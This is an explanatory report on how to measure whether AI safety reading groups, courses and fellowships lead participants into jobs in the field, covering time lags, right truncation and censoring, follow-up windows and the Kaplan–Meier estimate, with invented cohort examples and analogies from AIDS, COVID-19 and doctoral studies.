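# Time lags and follow-up periods in measuring what early AI safety courses and reading groups lead to

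## What is tracked between a first reading group and a full-time job

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through technical research on how AI systems behave and policy on how companies and governments build and use them. Many people first meet the field in a student reading group or a short online course, and some later work in it for a living. The organisations that run these groups and courses, and the donors who pay for them, would like to know how many participants go on to work in the field, and how many of those would have done so anyway.

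The obvious method is to count how many participants work in AI safety when the course begins and again afterwards. The second count usually has to come years later, because few people go straight from a reading group into a job. In that time, a lot besides the course can happen to a participant.

### The first course and the steps after it

Early exposure means a person's first structured contact with AI safety, through a program with a syllabus and a start date. Listening to a podcast or spending an evening reading essays does not count. A typical case is the introductory fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, the student group's own guide, describes as an eight-week reading group, not a paid position. About ten people meet weekly with two facilitators, eat dinner and do no work between meetings. The spring 2026 syllabus, in MIT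 AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, starts with a self-paced primer on machine learning, covers the ways AI systems can end up with goals their makers did not intend, and finishes with a week on research and careers. Purdue University's *AI Safety Purdue Hosting 8-week course* (2026) describes a lighter course that the university's student group ran in early 2026, with half an hour of reading and an hour of discussion each week for eight weeks.

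Online courses are about the same size. BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit, runs free ones worldwide. Its usual starting course, described in *AGI Strategy*, takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, with about eight participants in each discussion group. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Purdue's seminar takes 12 hours. Researchers may therefore be trying to measure, years later, the effect of less than one working week of study.

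Many people do not finish their first reading group. In autumn 2022, the Harvard and MIT student groups ran a joint introductory programme. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that more than 230 people applied, about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote the update.

People who continue after a first reading group often move on to more advanced reading. CAIAC, a student group at Columbia University, keeps its *Advanced Technical Fellowship* mainly for recent graduates of its introductory fellowship, and expects about three hours of independent work a week on top of a ninety-minute meeting. The next step is a project they can show to an employer. BlueDot Impact offers a 30-hour "project sprint" with weekly mentoring from an expert, and its *Technical AI Safety* describes the sprint as the way many alumni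 build their first portfolio piece.

Mentored research programmes are a much bigger commitment. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the research fellowship places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* describes a programme that pays fellows for ten weeks of research in Cambridge, England, from 18 January to 26 March 2027. Applications closed on 13 September 2026, so a successful applicant starts about four months after the deadline and finishes more than six months after it, and the fellowship is not itself a permanent job.

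The last step is getting hired, which can take months even for someone who is ready for the job. One senior professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Another organisation received 670 applications for one position. Most of the career changers interviewed had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences. They had an average of 15 years of work experience, so their route is weak evidence of how long a 20-year-old student needs.

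People don't have to take these steps in order. Some skip the project, repeat a course, or spend five years on a doctorate. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that 61 participants in an earlier BlueDot course answered a survey about their plans. The vast majority said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship, but many also mentioned more reading, or starting or finishing a degree. Two people who are equally enthusiastic in the final session can easily reach their first jobs three years apart.

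### Dating one participant

Tracking turns this untidy route into a few dates. Ines is an invented participant, and so are all her dates.

| Date | What happens to Ines | How tracking treats it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2024 | A university group admits her to its spring reading group | Time zero |
| 5 February 2024 | She attends the first session | Early exposure |
| October to December 2024 | She does a part-time project with a mentor | A step on the way |
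| 14 April 2025 | A research programme admits her | Time zero for that programme |
| 9 June 2025 | She starts ten weeks of paid, full-time research | Entry only under a loose definition |
| 12 January 2026 | She accepts a job offer | Not yet entry |
| 22 January 2026 | Two years have passed since time zero | A 24-month observation window closes |
| 2 March 2026 | She starts work at an AI safety organisation | Entry |

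*Entry* is the start of a person's first full-time AI safety role, under a definition fixed in advance. Fixing it in advance matters for cases like the June 2025 row. Ines enters 16 months after her first session if ten weeks of paid research count as a role, and after almost 25 months if they don't. Both rules are defensible, so an organiser who chooses between them after seeing the results can shorten the measured time to entry by nine months.

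The *lag* is the time from early exposure to entry, here just under 25 months. *Time zero*, an idea from medical research, is the date from which follow-up is counted. In *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) write that it should coincide with the moment when researchers establish who is eligible and who gets which treatment. These all happen together in a randomised trial, but in other studies somebody has to choose time zero afterwards, and they often choose wrongly. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational studies of drugs in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

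For a course, the admission decision meets the requirement well, but the last session does not, because the people still there have already shown that they keep attending. Suppose, as an invented outcome, that 12 of the 130 people who enrolled in the Harvard and MIT programme later entered the field, and that all 12 were among the 60 still attending. The entry rate would be 20% among those who stayed and about 9% among everyone who enrolled. The higher figure describes people selected partly for their persistence, which probably also helps in finding a job.

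The *observation window* is the period after time zero in which evaluators look for outcomes. Ines signed a contract ten days before the end of a 24-month window, but she still counts as not having entered. She counts as a success if the window is 30 months.

Finally, a *cohort* is everyone who started a programme in the same round. Ines belongs to both the reading group's spring 2024 cohort and the research programme's summer 2025 cohort, and she entered the field only ten and a half months after the research programme's time zero. Both programmes can truthfully report her as an alumna who now works in AI safety, so adding their alumni counts together counts her twice. The research programme will also look much faster than the reading group because she joined it later.

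### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

In 2022 the people who now run BlueDot Impact taught an online course on AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had designed the curriculum. The course was meant to teach the subject, motivate people to work in the field and help them find openings. It drew 450 applications, the organisers made 342 offers, and the cost was roughly £440 per student. BlueDot followed up two years later and published the results on 21 June 2024 as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024).

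BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 people (5%) were working on AI safety when it accepted them. It based this on a person-by-person review of their application forms, which had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. For the later count, its staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. Their count was 123 people working on AI safety approximately full-time.

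BlueDot reports its 123 "graduates" as 37% of 342, but the correct figure is 36%, a difference that changes nothing important. The 342 is the number of people offered a place, some of whom may never have attended. In 2022 BlueDot did not reliably know who did the readings or came to the sessions. Some facilitators reported attendance through a form, but most of the time it went unused. Including everyone who was offered a place avoids the problem of counting only those who persisted. However, it makes 36% a rate for people admitted to the course, and nobody can now work out the rate for those who took it.

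The increase from 18 to 123 is 105, and BlueDot divides these newcomers according to what they had written when they applied.

Twenty participants had expressed no interest in an AI safety career and either intended to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot compared their plans from January 2022 with what they went on to do, read their survey answers, and judged that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course. In the conclusion of the same post, BlueDot makes this claim about all 20.

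The other 85 had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so, but were not yet contributing. For this group, BlueDot claims instead that the course helped them find roles sooner and made them better at those roles. It bases this claim on what they wrote in the survey.

How much the course achieved depends heavily on which group one counts. At £440 for each of 342 places, the course cost about £150,000, or around £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers and £7,500 for each of the 20. The line between the groups is also imprecise because it rests on an application form, and applicants to an alignment course have a reason to sound keen on alignment, so a few of the 85 may have been less committed in January 2022 than they claimed.

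By the definitions above, BlueDot's study has a clear cohort and a sensible time zero, the decision to accept. Its observation window is a little vague. The survey went out in January 2024, but the post doesn't date the online searches, so the window could be anywhere from about 24 to 29 months. Entry is the weakest part. BlueDot counted who was working in AI safety at two moments, which doesn't show when each person started, so lags can't be calculated from the count. Someone who started a job in April 2022 is counted the same way as someone who started in December 2023, and someone who started in 2022 and quit a year later isn't counted as an entrant at all.

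Subtracting 18 from 123 gives the number of newcomers, 105, only if all 18 were still in the field two years later. If three of them had left, to take a hypothetical figure, there would be 108 newcomers. The 18 also could not enter a field they were already in, so the fairer rate of entry is 105 out of the remaining 324, or 32%.

The two counts were also collected differently. Applicants answer direct questions about their experience on a form, whereas a search of public profiles finds only what people chose to post. BlueDot gives no response rate for the survey, so it is unclear how many of the 123 confirmed their work themselves and how many BlueDot inferred from a job title.

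Far more of these people were working on AI safety in 2024 than in 2022, and no plausible correction to the arithmetic would change that. But the course did not necessarily cause the increase, because at least three other things had changed between the two counts. The participants were two years older, and anyone halfway through a degree in January 2022 had had time to graduate and look for full-time work. Some of them had become harder to trace, so the 219 people outside BlueDot's later count include both people who do something else and people whose safety work left no sign online. The field had also grown. BlueDot wrote in 2024 that its graduates now had "far more opportunities" in AI safety, and people who had never taken the course had far more too.

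## How long the path takes, and why most estimates of it are biased

BlueDot's two counts can't show how long anyone took to get into the field. A few other organisations give figures for this, ranging from five months to four years. Much of that variation arises because they use different events as the start and end points.

### What the published figures measure

The oldest of these figures comes from a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It surveyed people who did, or might do, the work it thought most important for the long-run future. That work included AI safety as well as biosecurity and building up effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The median respondent had come across effective altruism or related ideas at age 20, in 2015.

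The newest source is Kairos's announcement of a $50 million grant (Kairos, 2026). Kairos runs SPAR, a remote research mentoring programme, and Pathfinder, which supports the organisers of university AI safety groups. In between is a remark about how long MATS has to wait for its results, which its director, Ryan Kidd, made in an online discussion in 2026.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Whose times |
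|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020: 2 to 4 years | First hearing of effective altruism or related ideas | Coming to the attention of its advisers | 217 people, invited because advisers rated their careers highly |
| Kidd, 2026: 6 to 18 months | End of the MATS fellowship | A new organisation, a leading role or field-defining research | MATS's most important successes |
| Kairos, when it started in 2024: 1 to 3 years | Not stated, presumably joining a programme | "Impact", not defined | The top talent it supported |
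| Kairos, 2026: 5 to 9 months | As above | As above | Its most promising participants |

None of these figures measures the time from a first reading group to a first full-time job. Open Philanthropy's can start with a blog post, and it ends when an adviser notices someone, which may be well before or after that person is hired. Kidd's starts at the end of MATS, a selective fellowship, so it omits the time people spent getting in. Adding the two figures wouldn't give the length of the whole path, because they describe different people and the periods may overlap.

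Open Philanthropy's staff inferred the two to four years rather than measuring the gap for each person. They had asked advisers for people who had come to their attention since 2017, and the respondents' median year of first exposure was about 2015. That year is approximate because staff calculated it by subtracting one age from another.

Individual careers vary more than the figures in the table. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, includes short histories of people whose work she thinks highly of. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He took two bachelor's-level courses in parallel, then a master's and most of a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he began safety research on the side with a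 grant, and in early 2023 he went through MATS and then founded Apollo Research. He took about eight years to get from the book to full-time work, while Kidd took two or three years to make a similar move. Kidd came to expect advanced AI soon in about 2020, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and the MATS pilot, and has co-led MATS since late 2022.

Both numbers depend on the starting event. A book does not count as early exposure, so if MATS was Hobbhahn's first structured programme, his lag was a matter of months. Kidd had been reading LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, since high school, and counting from then would add years to his lag. Adam Kaufman's history is the closest to the path this report follows, but it has no dates. He joined a Harvard reading group, met his future boss at a retreat, did MATS and stayed on at Redwood Research, an AI safety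 organisation.

Bergal says she cherry-picked these people to some extent. She chose people who had started safety work within the past five years and had already accomplished something in it. Someone who joined a reading group in 2023 and will finish a doctorate in 2029 could not be on her list, however good they turn out to be.

### Why recent entrants look fast

That missing doctoral student is an example of right truncation. Data are right-truncated when they include only people who have already entered, so long lags are missing from recent cohorts. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain this with a list of everyone who had died by 5 April 2020, in the first wave of COVID-19. A patient whose symptoms began on 20 March is on the list only if they died in less than 16 days. For a patient whose symptoms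 began on 31 March, the limit is five days. Patients who fell ill later will therefore have a shorter average time to death on this list, even if the disease progresses the same way in both groups.

Reading groups have the same problem over years instead of days. In an invented example, a course admits one cohort at the start of each year for four years, and 100 people from each cohort will eventually enter the field. In every cohort, 20 of those 100 enter in the first year after starting the course, 30 in the second, 30 in the third and 20 in the fourth, on average halfway through the year. At the end of the fourth year, the organiser looks up everyone who now has a job in AI safety and works out how long each of them took.

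| Invented cohort | Years since it started | Entered so far | Mean lag of those who entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 4 | 100 | 2.0 years |
| Second oldest | 3 | 80 | 1.6 years |
| Second newest | 2 | 50 | 1.1 years |
| Newest | 1 | 20 | 0.5 years |

The newest cohort's average time to entry is only six months because its members started a year ago, so none of them can have taken longer than a year. On a chart, this makes the time to entry seem to have fallen by three-quarters. Pooling the cohorts reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The 250 entrants have a mean lag of 1.6 years, while the true mean is 2.0 years.

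The error comes from starting with people who have jobs and looking backwards, not from mistakes in collecting the data. The people on the list are real, the dates are right, and the organiser's search may have found everyone with a job.

### What happened with AIDS

Medical researchers made a similar estimate in the 1980s. They needed to know how long people carried HIV before developing AIDS, because the number of undiagnosed infections per reported case depended on it. Most patients did not know when they had caught the virus, but for people infected by a blood transfusion, hospitals had a record of the transfusion date.

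Among the AIDS cases from transfusions known by the mid-1980s, the average time from infection to diagnosis was 2.6 years. Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986), in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period*, warned that this was probably too low, because researchers had followed infected people for only a short time relative to how long the disease can take to develop. Correcting for this statistically raised the mean to 4.5 years, with wide confidence limits. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, reanalysed the problem and got 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) put the median in the city's gay community at 9.8 years. Cooley, Myers and Hamill (1996), in *A meta-analysis of estimates of the AIDS incubation distribution*,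 combined 12 studies and found a median of about ten years.

The first average was roughly a quarter of the later estimate. Truncation explains only part of the difference. The later studies covered people infected in other ways, and some report medians instead of means. Age also matters a great deal. Medley and colleagues found a mean of under two years for children infected before the age of five. But the early figure could hardly have been near ten years, because almost nobody had yet been infected for that long.

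Most university AI safety groups and large online courses are only a few years old, but a student who takes an introductory course at 19 and wants a doctorate may need eight years before starting work in the field.

### Working backwards from the longest lag

Statisticians have a correction for this, which is simple enough to do by hand in the invented example. It starts with the longest lag and works down.

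Only the oldest cohort has had four years to enter. Of its 100 entrants, 20 entered in the fourth year, so 80% of people who enter within four years do so within three. The two oldest cohorts have both had at least three years. Of the 160 people in them who entered within three years, 60 entered in the third, so 62.5% had entered by the end of year two. The three oldest cohorts have all had at least two years. Of the 150 people in them who entered within two years, 60, or 40%, entered in the first.

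Multiplying these together recovers the proportions built into the example: 80% have entered within three years, 50% (80% × 62.5%) within two, and 20% (50% × 40%) within one. The mean lag is again 2.0 years. Each step uses only cohorts in which that lag could have been observed, so the newest cohort's misleadingly short six months doesn't bias the estimate.

The correction can matter a lot in real data. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* applies one to 65 early COVID-19 cases from Wuhan, recorded up to 20 January 2020, which raises the estimated mean incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days. The same method gave 4.84 days both for a larger set of Wuhan cases that ran to 9 February and for cases from outside the city, so the early corrected figure held up well. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions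 of infectious diseases* recommends publishing both the corrected and the uncorrected estimate, which an organiser could do just as easily.

One limit of this calculation is that its first step uses only the oldest cohort. If that cohort was a pilot with six entrants, one person more or less changes every later figure. Seaman and colleagues advise ending the calculation at a shorter maximum lag when this happens.

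The correction also can't estimate lags longer than the oldest cohort has been running. In the example, 20% of those who enter within four years do so in the first year. If as many people again enter in years six to nine, after a doctorate, the organiser's list at the end of year four will look the same as if nobody did. Similarly, Seaman and colleagues note that some COVID-19 patients might survive for a long time on ventilators, and that nobody could tell this from the early deaths. Extrapolating from a smooth curve fitted to the early lags doesn't help much, since the curve can fit those lags perfectly and still be wrong about later ones.

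The simple version pools the cohorts and assumes that the lag does not depend on when people started, so it is poorly suited to testing whether the path has become faster. Readers can still test this by comparing cohorts over a span that all of them have completed. In the example, 50 people in each of the three oldest cohorts entered within two years, and 20 of those 50 entered in the first year. If that share had risen from 40% to 60% across the cohorts, people who enter within two years really would be arriving sooner.

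Epidemiologists often had to accept truncated data because nobody had a list of everyone who was infected, but course organisers have an admissions spreadsheet. If they include people who have not entered the field in the analysis, the data are right-censored instead, meaning that follow-up ends before some people have entered. Right censoring is easier to deal with than truncation.

### What growth does to the average

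Organisers can run into a related problem even if they don't compare cohorts. Suppose an AI safety organisation asks everyone who enters the field this year when they took their first course. With the invented lags and a steady intake, their answers give the correct mean lag of 2.0 years. Twenty of the new entrants come from the cohort that started four years ago, 30 from the next, 30 from the one after and 20 from the newest.

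If the intake doubles every year, the four cohorts contain 100, 200, 400 and 800 future entrants. This year's entrants are 20 people from the oldest cohort, 60 from the next, 120 from the one after and 160 from the newest. Their mean lag is 1.3 years. Each person takes as long as before, but the newest cohort is so large that its few fast people outnumber the slow people from the oldest cohort. The COVID-19 researchers had the same problem and chose the January data for their demonstration partly because infections were growing exponentially at the time.

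A shrinking intake pushes the average up instead. In the 1980s, American universities worried that doctorates were taking much longer. Bowen, Lord and Sosa (1991), in *Measuring time to the doctorate*, called the usual evidence "seriously misleading" because it grouped people by the year they received their degree. The number of people starting doctorates had been falling, so each year's graduates included a growing proportion of slow finishers from earlier, larger classes. A national report had found that time to degree rose by about 30% over two decades, but Bowen later put the real increase nearer 10%. With the invented AI safety lags, an intake that halves every year would raise the apparent mean from 2.0 to 2.7 years.

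Grouping people by the year they started and following each group for the same length of time removes both problems. For doctorates, this mostly meant re-sorting existing records.

### Has the path really become faster?

Kairos says its most promising participants now take five to nine months to have an impact, where it once estimated one to three years. It had considered redirecting much of its effort away from early-career people because they seemed too slow, but it now gives the shorter time as a reason to put more into university groups.

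Kairos says in a footnote that the promising participants might be the top 10% of people in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, though it is hard to be precise. Its staff noticed many of these people recently "converting unusually fast compared to when we started doing fieldbuilding". Kairos puts this down mainly to urgency, with more people dropping out of university to work on AI safety directly, or leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain quickly.

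Truncation could produce much of this pattern without any urgency. Kairos started in mid-2024, so by September 2026 nobody could have joined one of its own programmes much more than two years earlier. For someone who joined SPAR in early 2024, before Kairos took it over, the longest possible lag was about two and a half years. The staff were looking at "recent behaviour", and anyone who joined in the past year and completed the path must have done so in less than 12 months. The newest cohort in the invented example has a mean of six months, which is well within Kairos's new range.

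Kairos has grown quickly. Pathfinder went from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, and SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over. Even if a programme with the invented lags grew fivefold every year, the mean lag among a year's entrants would drop only from two years to about ten months. That is still slightly above five to nine months, so growth alone probably doesn't explain that range, but growth combined with a tendency to forget slow cases could.

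A change in who makes up the top 10% could also make the path look shorter. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos thinks that many of the extra applications are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has also risen. The top tenth of a much larger pool may include more people who were nearly ready for a job when they applied. They would find jobs sooner even if neither the programme nor the mood of the times had sped anyone up. The bias would be worse if staff revised their view of who was promising after seeing what happened, because people who got jobs within four months would look more promising.

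The older estimate is also an imperfect baseline. Kairos made it around the time it started, before it had a long record of its own, whereas the newer estimate is based on observing people. And some of what Kairos describes as fast conversion does not yet amount to entering the field. Someone who quits a job to retrain has made a serious commitment but hasn't started full-time work in AI safety.

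Kairos may still be partly right. Truncation can make people look faster than they are, but it wouldn't explain a larger share of participants taking risks such as dropping out of university, if that is happening. A reply in the comments under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also puts the time from getting engaged to doing useful work at under a year in many cases, even for some university students. But that estimate comes from watching people who went on to do useful work, so it has the same weakness as Kairos's observation.

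Kairos could settle much of this with records it probably has. It would need to define the promising group in advance, for example by admission score, and record whether and when each member started a full-time role, counting the many who never did. It could then compare rounds by the share of the whole group that entered within nine months, using only rounds that began at least nine months ago. Suppose, hypothetically, that 8 of 40 top-ranked participants from 2024 entered within nine months. If 8 of 40 from 2025 also did, the path is no faster, regardless of the average lag among entrants. If 16 of 40 did, more people are entering early, and comparing the two groups' experience at admission would help show whether Kairos had just admitted people who were further along.

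In the same announcement, Kairos says it has identified around 80 past participants who now work full-time at core AI safety organisations. Its staff had an AI agent search for people in such roles and then checked each one by hand. That is a reasonable way to count placements, but an average lag calculated from those 80 people would be biased in the same way.

### Surveys of people who have already arrived

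Truncation also affects which programmes get credit. A common way to find out what works is to ask established people what influenced them, and most of them encountered those influences years ago.

Open Philanthropy ran into this problem in its 2020 survey. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, so non-response was a smaller worry than the choice of whom to invite. Staff wanted to learn about recent influences, so they looked for people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017, but many respondents had been shaped by earlier influences. Staff described the sample as "medium recency". People who discovered these ideas in 2012 and impressed the advisers by 2014 were mostly excluded, and people who discovered them in 2019 and needed four years had not yet been noticed. Missing the early, fast group makes the typical lag look longer, while missing the recent, slow group makes it look shorter.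 Nobody knows which effect was larger, which is another reason to treat the two to four years as a rough guide.

A survey with few newcomers can understate a recent influence such as podcasts, and a funder who relies on it might conclude that they don't work. About 2% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had discovered effective altruism through a podcast, compared with about 7% in a much broader survey of the movement in the same year. Open Philanthropy attributed the difference to having few newcomers in its sample. In the broader survey, only 3% of people who had got involved before 2017 named a podcast, and there had been a surge of podcast listeners in 2020.

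Coefficient Giving repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 82 of them (25%) named a university group, and only five (about 2%) named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course that BlueDot's founders ran. But Bergal warns that the answers mainly capture effects from 2020 to 2022, and someone who joined the online course in January 2022 had had less than two years to make progress in their career by the time of the survey.

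The obvious rival explanation is size. "University group" covers every group at every university over many years, including general effective altruism groups, whereas the online course was a single programme with a few hundred places in its 2022 round. In the invented cohorts, a programme that has run for four years has 250 entrants, and an equally good one that started a year ago has 20, a ratio of more than 12 to 1. The older programme has had four times as many participants, which explains a factor of four. The remaining factor of about three arises only because the newer programme's participants have had less time to enter the field. The real ratio, 82 to 5, is about 16 to 1, so age and size could account for it even if the online course was just as effective per person. They could also be hiding a real difference in either direction.

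The survey's categories also overlap. Kaufman's Harvard reading group used the AI Safety Fundamentals name, but someone with his history would presumably have written down the university group. Kidd took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course but didn't include it among the seven influences he listed for Bergal. Coefficient Giving also found some respondents through organisations that run such programmes, and respondents knew they were answering a funder of many of those programmes.

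A fairer comparison would take everyone who joined a university group in, say, autumn 2021 and everyone who started the online course that autumn, and measure what share of each had entered the field by autumn 2024. That requires membership lists from 2021, which many student groups may not have kept.

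## Choosing a follow-up period and comparing cohorts of different ages

An organiser who has kept the membership lists still has to decide how long to follow the people on them. Six months after an introductory course, few of its students will have AI safety jobs, however good the course was. After ten years it would be much clearer what the course led to, but the donors who wanted to know will have made their decisions long before.

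### How long to wait

The observation window should be long enough to include a good share of the people who will eventually enter. If 30% of everyone admitted eventually enters, with the invented lags from the last section (20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of entrants in years one to four), an organiser will measure an entry rate of 6% with a 12-month window, 15% with 24 months, 24% with 36 and 30% with 48.

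All four figures are correct as long as each is reported with its follow-up window. Short windows mislead mainly when two programmes have different lags. For example, a second programme might retrain experienced engineers, 12% of whom enter the field, all within a year. It would look twice as good as the first programme at 12 months (12% against 6%), slightly worse at 24 months, and much worse at 48 months (12% against 30%).

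Organisers who don't yet know their own time lags can start from informed guesses. Yixiong and Parv write in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry, while most graduate students just need to refocus their research. An organiser at the University of Chicago replied that going from "very junior" to a job at a good research organisation probably takes three years or more. Based on those guesses, a course full of first-years needs a follow-up period of at least three years, and a course for doctoral students could use a shorter one.

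*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes, proposes checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. One commenter, who compared the programmes with global health projects, thought measuring faster career progress might take three to five years. Eighteen months seems reasonable for a selective research fellowship but short for a first reading group. Ines, the invented participant from the first section, counts as a success for her research programme but a failure for her reading group if both use an 18-month window.

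The date of a decision sometimes limits the follow-up window more than the lags do. Kairos has funding for two years, so its funder will presumably consider a renewal around September 2028. If collecting the data takes three months, follow-up has to stop in June 2028. A 24-month window then covers only people admitted by June 2026, before Kairos announced the grant, so the funder can't have two-year results for anyone whose place the grant paid for. A 12-month window covers people admitted by June 2027, but with lags like the invented ones it would miss four-fifths of those who will eventually enter. Kairos and its funder could agree now to base the renewal on 24-month results for the older rounds, 12-month results for people admitted in the first nine months of the grant, and early indicators for everyone admitted after that.

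The follow-up window must be the same length for every cohort in a comparison, and everyone in each cohort must have had the full time. *Conversion rates* (2017), a post by Spotify's first data analyst, makes this point with startups. When he wrote it in May 2017, companies founded in December 2016 were only about five months old, so he could follow the 2016 cohort as a whole for only that long. A course with rolling admissions has the same problem, and the easiest solution is to count each person's window from their own admission.

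Organisers should also write down the window before they see any results. The audit found that none of the 17 programmes had specified its outcome measures before a cohort ran. BlueDot states a window, saying that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, but according to the audit, BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted.

### Ever entered, working now, or still there a year later

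Some people enter the field and later leave, and whether a study counts them depends on the outcome it measures. "Ever entered" includes everyone who has started a full-time AI safety role by the end of the window. "Working in the field on the survey date" includes only people who have such a role that day. "Still there after a year" includes people who stayed in the field for at least 12 months after entering.

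These measures change differently as the follow-up period gets longer. Suppose a course admits 100 people together, and 30 of them eventually enter the field after the usual lags. Each of the 30 enters halfway through a year, and a third of them leave for good nine months after entering.

| Years since admission | Ever entered | Working in the field now | Stayed at least a year |
|---|---|---|---|
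| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 24 | 19 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 22 | 16 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The number of people who have ever entered the field can only rise, but the number currently working in it peaks at 22 and then falls, because people keep leaving after the last newcomers have arrived. The number who stayed a year starts at zero and catches up only in year five, so a retention measure needs about a year more of follow-up than an entry measure. It also needs a denominator that includes only people who entered at least a year ago. At the end of year two, there are six such people, and four of them stayed a year. Dividing those four by all 15 entrants gives a retention rate of 27%, which is too low because nine of the 15 entered within the past six months.

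The right measure depends on what a programme is supposed to achieve. University of Mississippi's *No straight line to change* (2025) describes patterns that the evaluator Mark Lipsey proposed in 1990, in which a programme's effect can last, arrive late, disappear at once or fade slowly. Counting everyone who has "ever entered" the field can't show fading, since someone who worked in it for three months in 2023 still counts in 2030.

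Published reports often mix these measures. MATS surveyed its first four cohorts in 2024 and found that 78% of respondents were then working on alignment, whether in a job, in an internship or independently, and that 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. Only the first figure can fall as a cohort ages. Both figures combine people who started in the winter of 2021–22 with people who started in the summer of 2023.

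Two later figures are close to that 78%. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni now worked in AI safety or security. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collected over 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and estimated that around 80% were "still working" in the field. These figures don't show how many fellows stay long term. Clay's profiles include current participants, and combining recent and older alumni can hide how many of the older ones have left. If 57 of 60 recent alumni work in the field and only 27 of 45 older ones do, the pooled share is also 80%. Clay calls his estimate directional, says he had no formal definition of AI safety work, and lists retention after one, two and three years as a question others could answer with his data.

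### Why a pooled count comes out too low

Suppose a course admits 100 people in its first year, then 200, 400 and 800. In every cohort, 30% will eventually enter, with the same invented lags as before. At the end of the fourth year, the organiser looks everyone up.

| Invented cohort | Admitted | Years of follow-up | Entered so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 100 | 4 | 30 | 30% |
| Second oldest | 200 | 3 | 48 | 24% |
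| Second newest | 400 | 2 | 60 | 15% |
| Newest | 800 | 1 | 48 | 6% |
| All | 1,500 | 1 to 4 | 186 | 12.4% |

The course's true rate is 30%, but the organiser calculates 12.4% even after finding every entrant, because more than half the people in the denominator joined within the past year. The last column also seems to show the course getting steadily worse, although only its size has changed.

The 1,314 people who haven't entered are right-censored. The organiser knows that each of them has gone more than one, two, three or four years without entering, but not when or whether they will. Altman and Bland (1998), in *Time to event (survival) data*, call such censoring the distinguishing feature of survival data. Statisticians use that name for times to any event, including good ones such as conception or leaving hospital.

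Spotify had this problem in its early years. According to *Conversion rates*, only a small fraction of its free users had switched to paying, the fraction was flat or falling, and record labels doubted it would ever be large. Yet in some cohorts that had used the service for more than two years, 40–50% of users had switched. The overall fraction was low because the number of free users was growing so fast that most of them had only just joined.

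The same post analyses 1,836 startups, 243 of which had been sold or floated on the stock market. A simple chart by founding year showed newer companies succeeding less often, and another showed them succeeding faster. Both patterns appear whenever recent cohorts have had less time, so the charts alone could not show whether newer companies were doing worse. Comparing the companies at equal ages suggested that they were.

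The simplest way to compare the invented course's cohorts fairly is to measure each one at 12 months, when all four have an entry rate of 6%. This comparison correctly shows that the course has not got worse, but it ignores all the organiser's data from years two to four.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate, step by step

The Kaplan–Meier method, which dates from 1958, uses all of the follow-up data. For each year after admission, it takes the people who had not yet entered the field and whom the organiser could still observe, and calculates the share who entered that year.

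All 1,500 people have been observed for at least a year, and 90 of them (6 + 12 + 24 + 48), or 6.0%, entered during their first year.

The second-year rate leaves out the newest cohort because its second year hasn't happened yet. The other three cohorts had 700 people. Of these, 42 entered in year one, and 63 of the remaining 658 (9.6%) entered in year two.

Only the two oldest cohorts have had a third year, in which 27 of their 255 remaining people entered (10.6%). In the fourth year, 6 of the oldest cohort's 76 remaining people entered (7.9%).

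| Year after admission | Not yet entered and still observed | Entered that year | Entry rate | Share of people not yet entered by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 90 | 6.0% | 94% |
| 2 | 658 | 63 | 9.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 255 | 27 | 10.6% | 76% |
| 4 | 76 | 6 | 7.9% | 70% |

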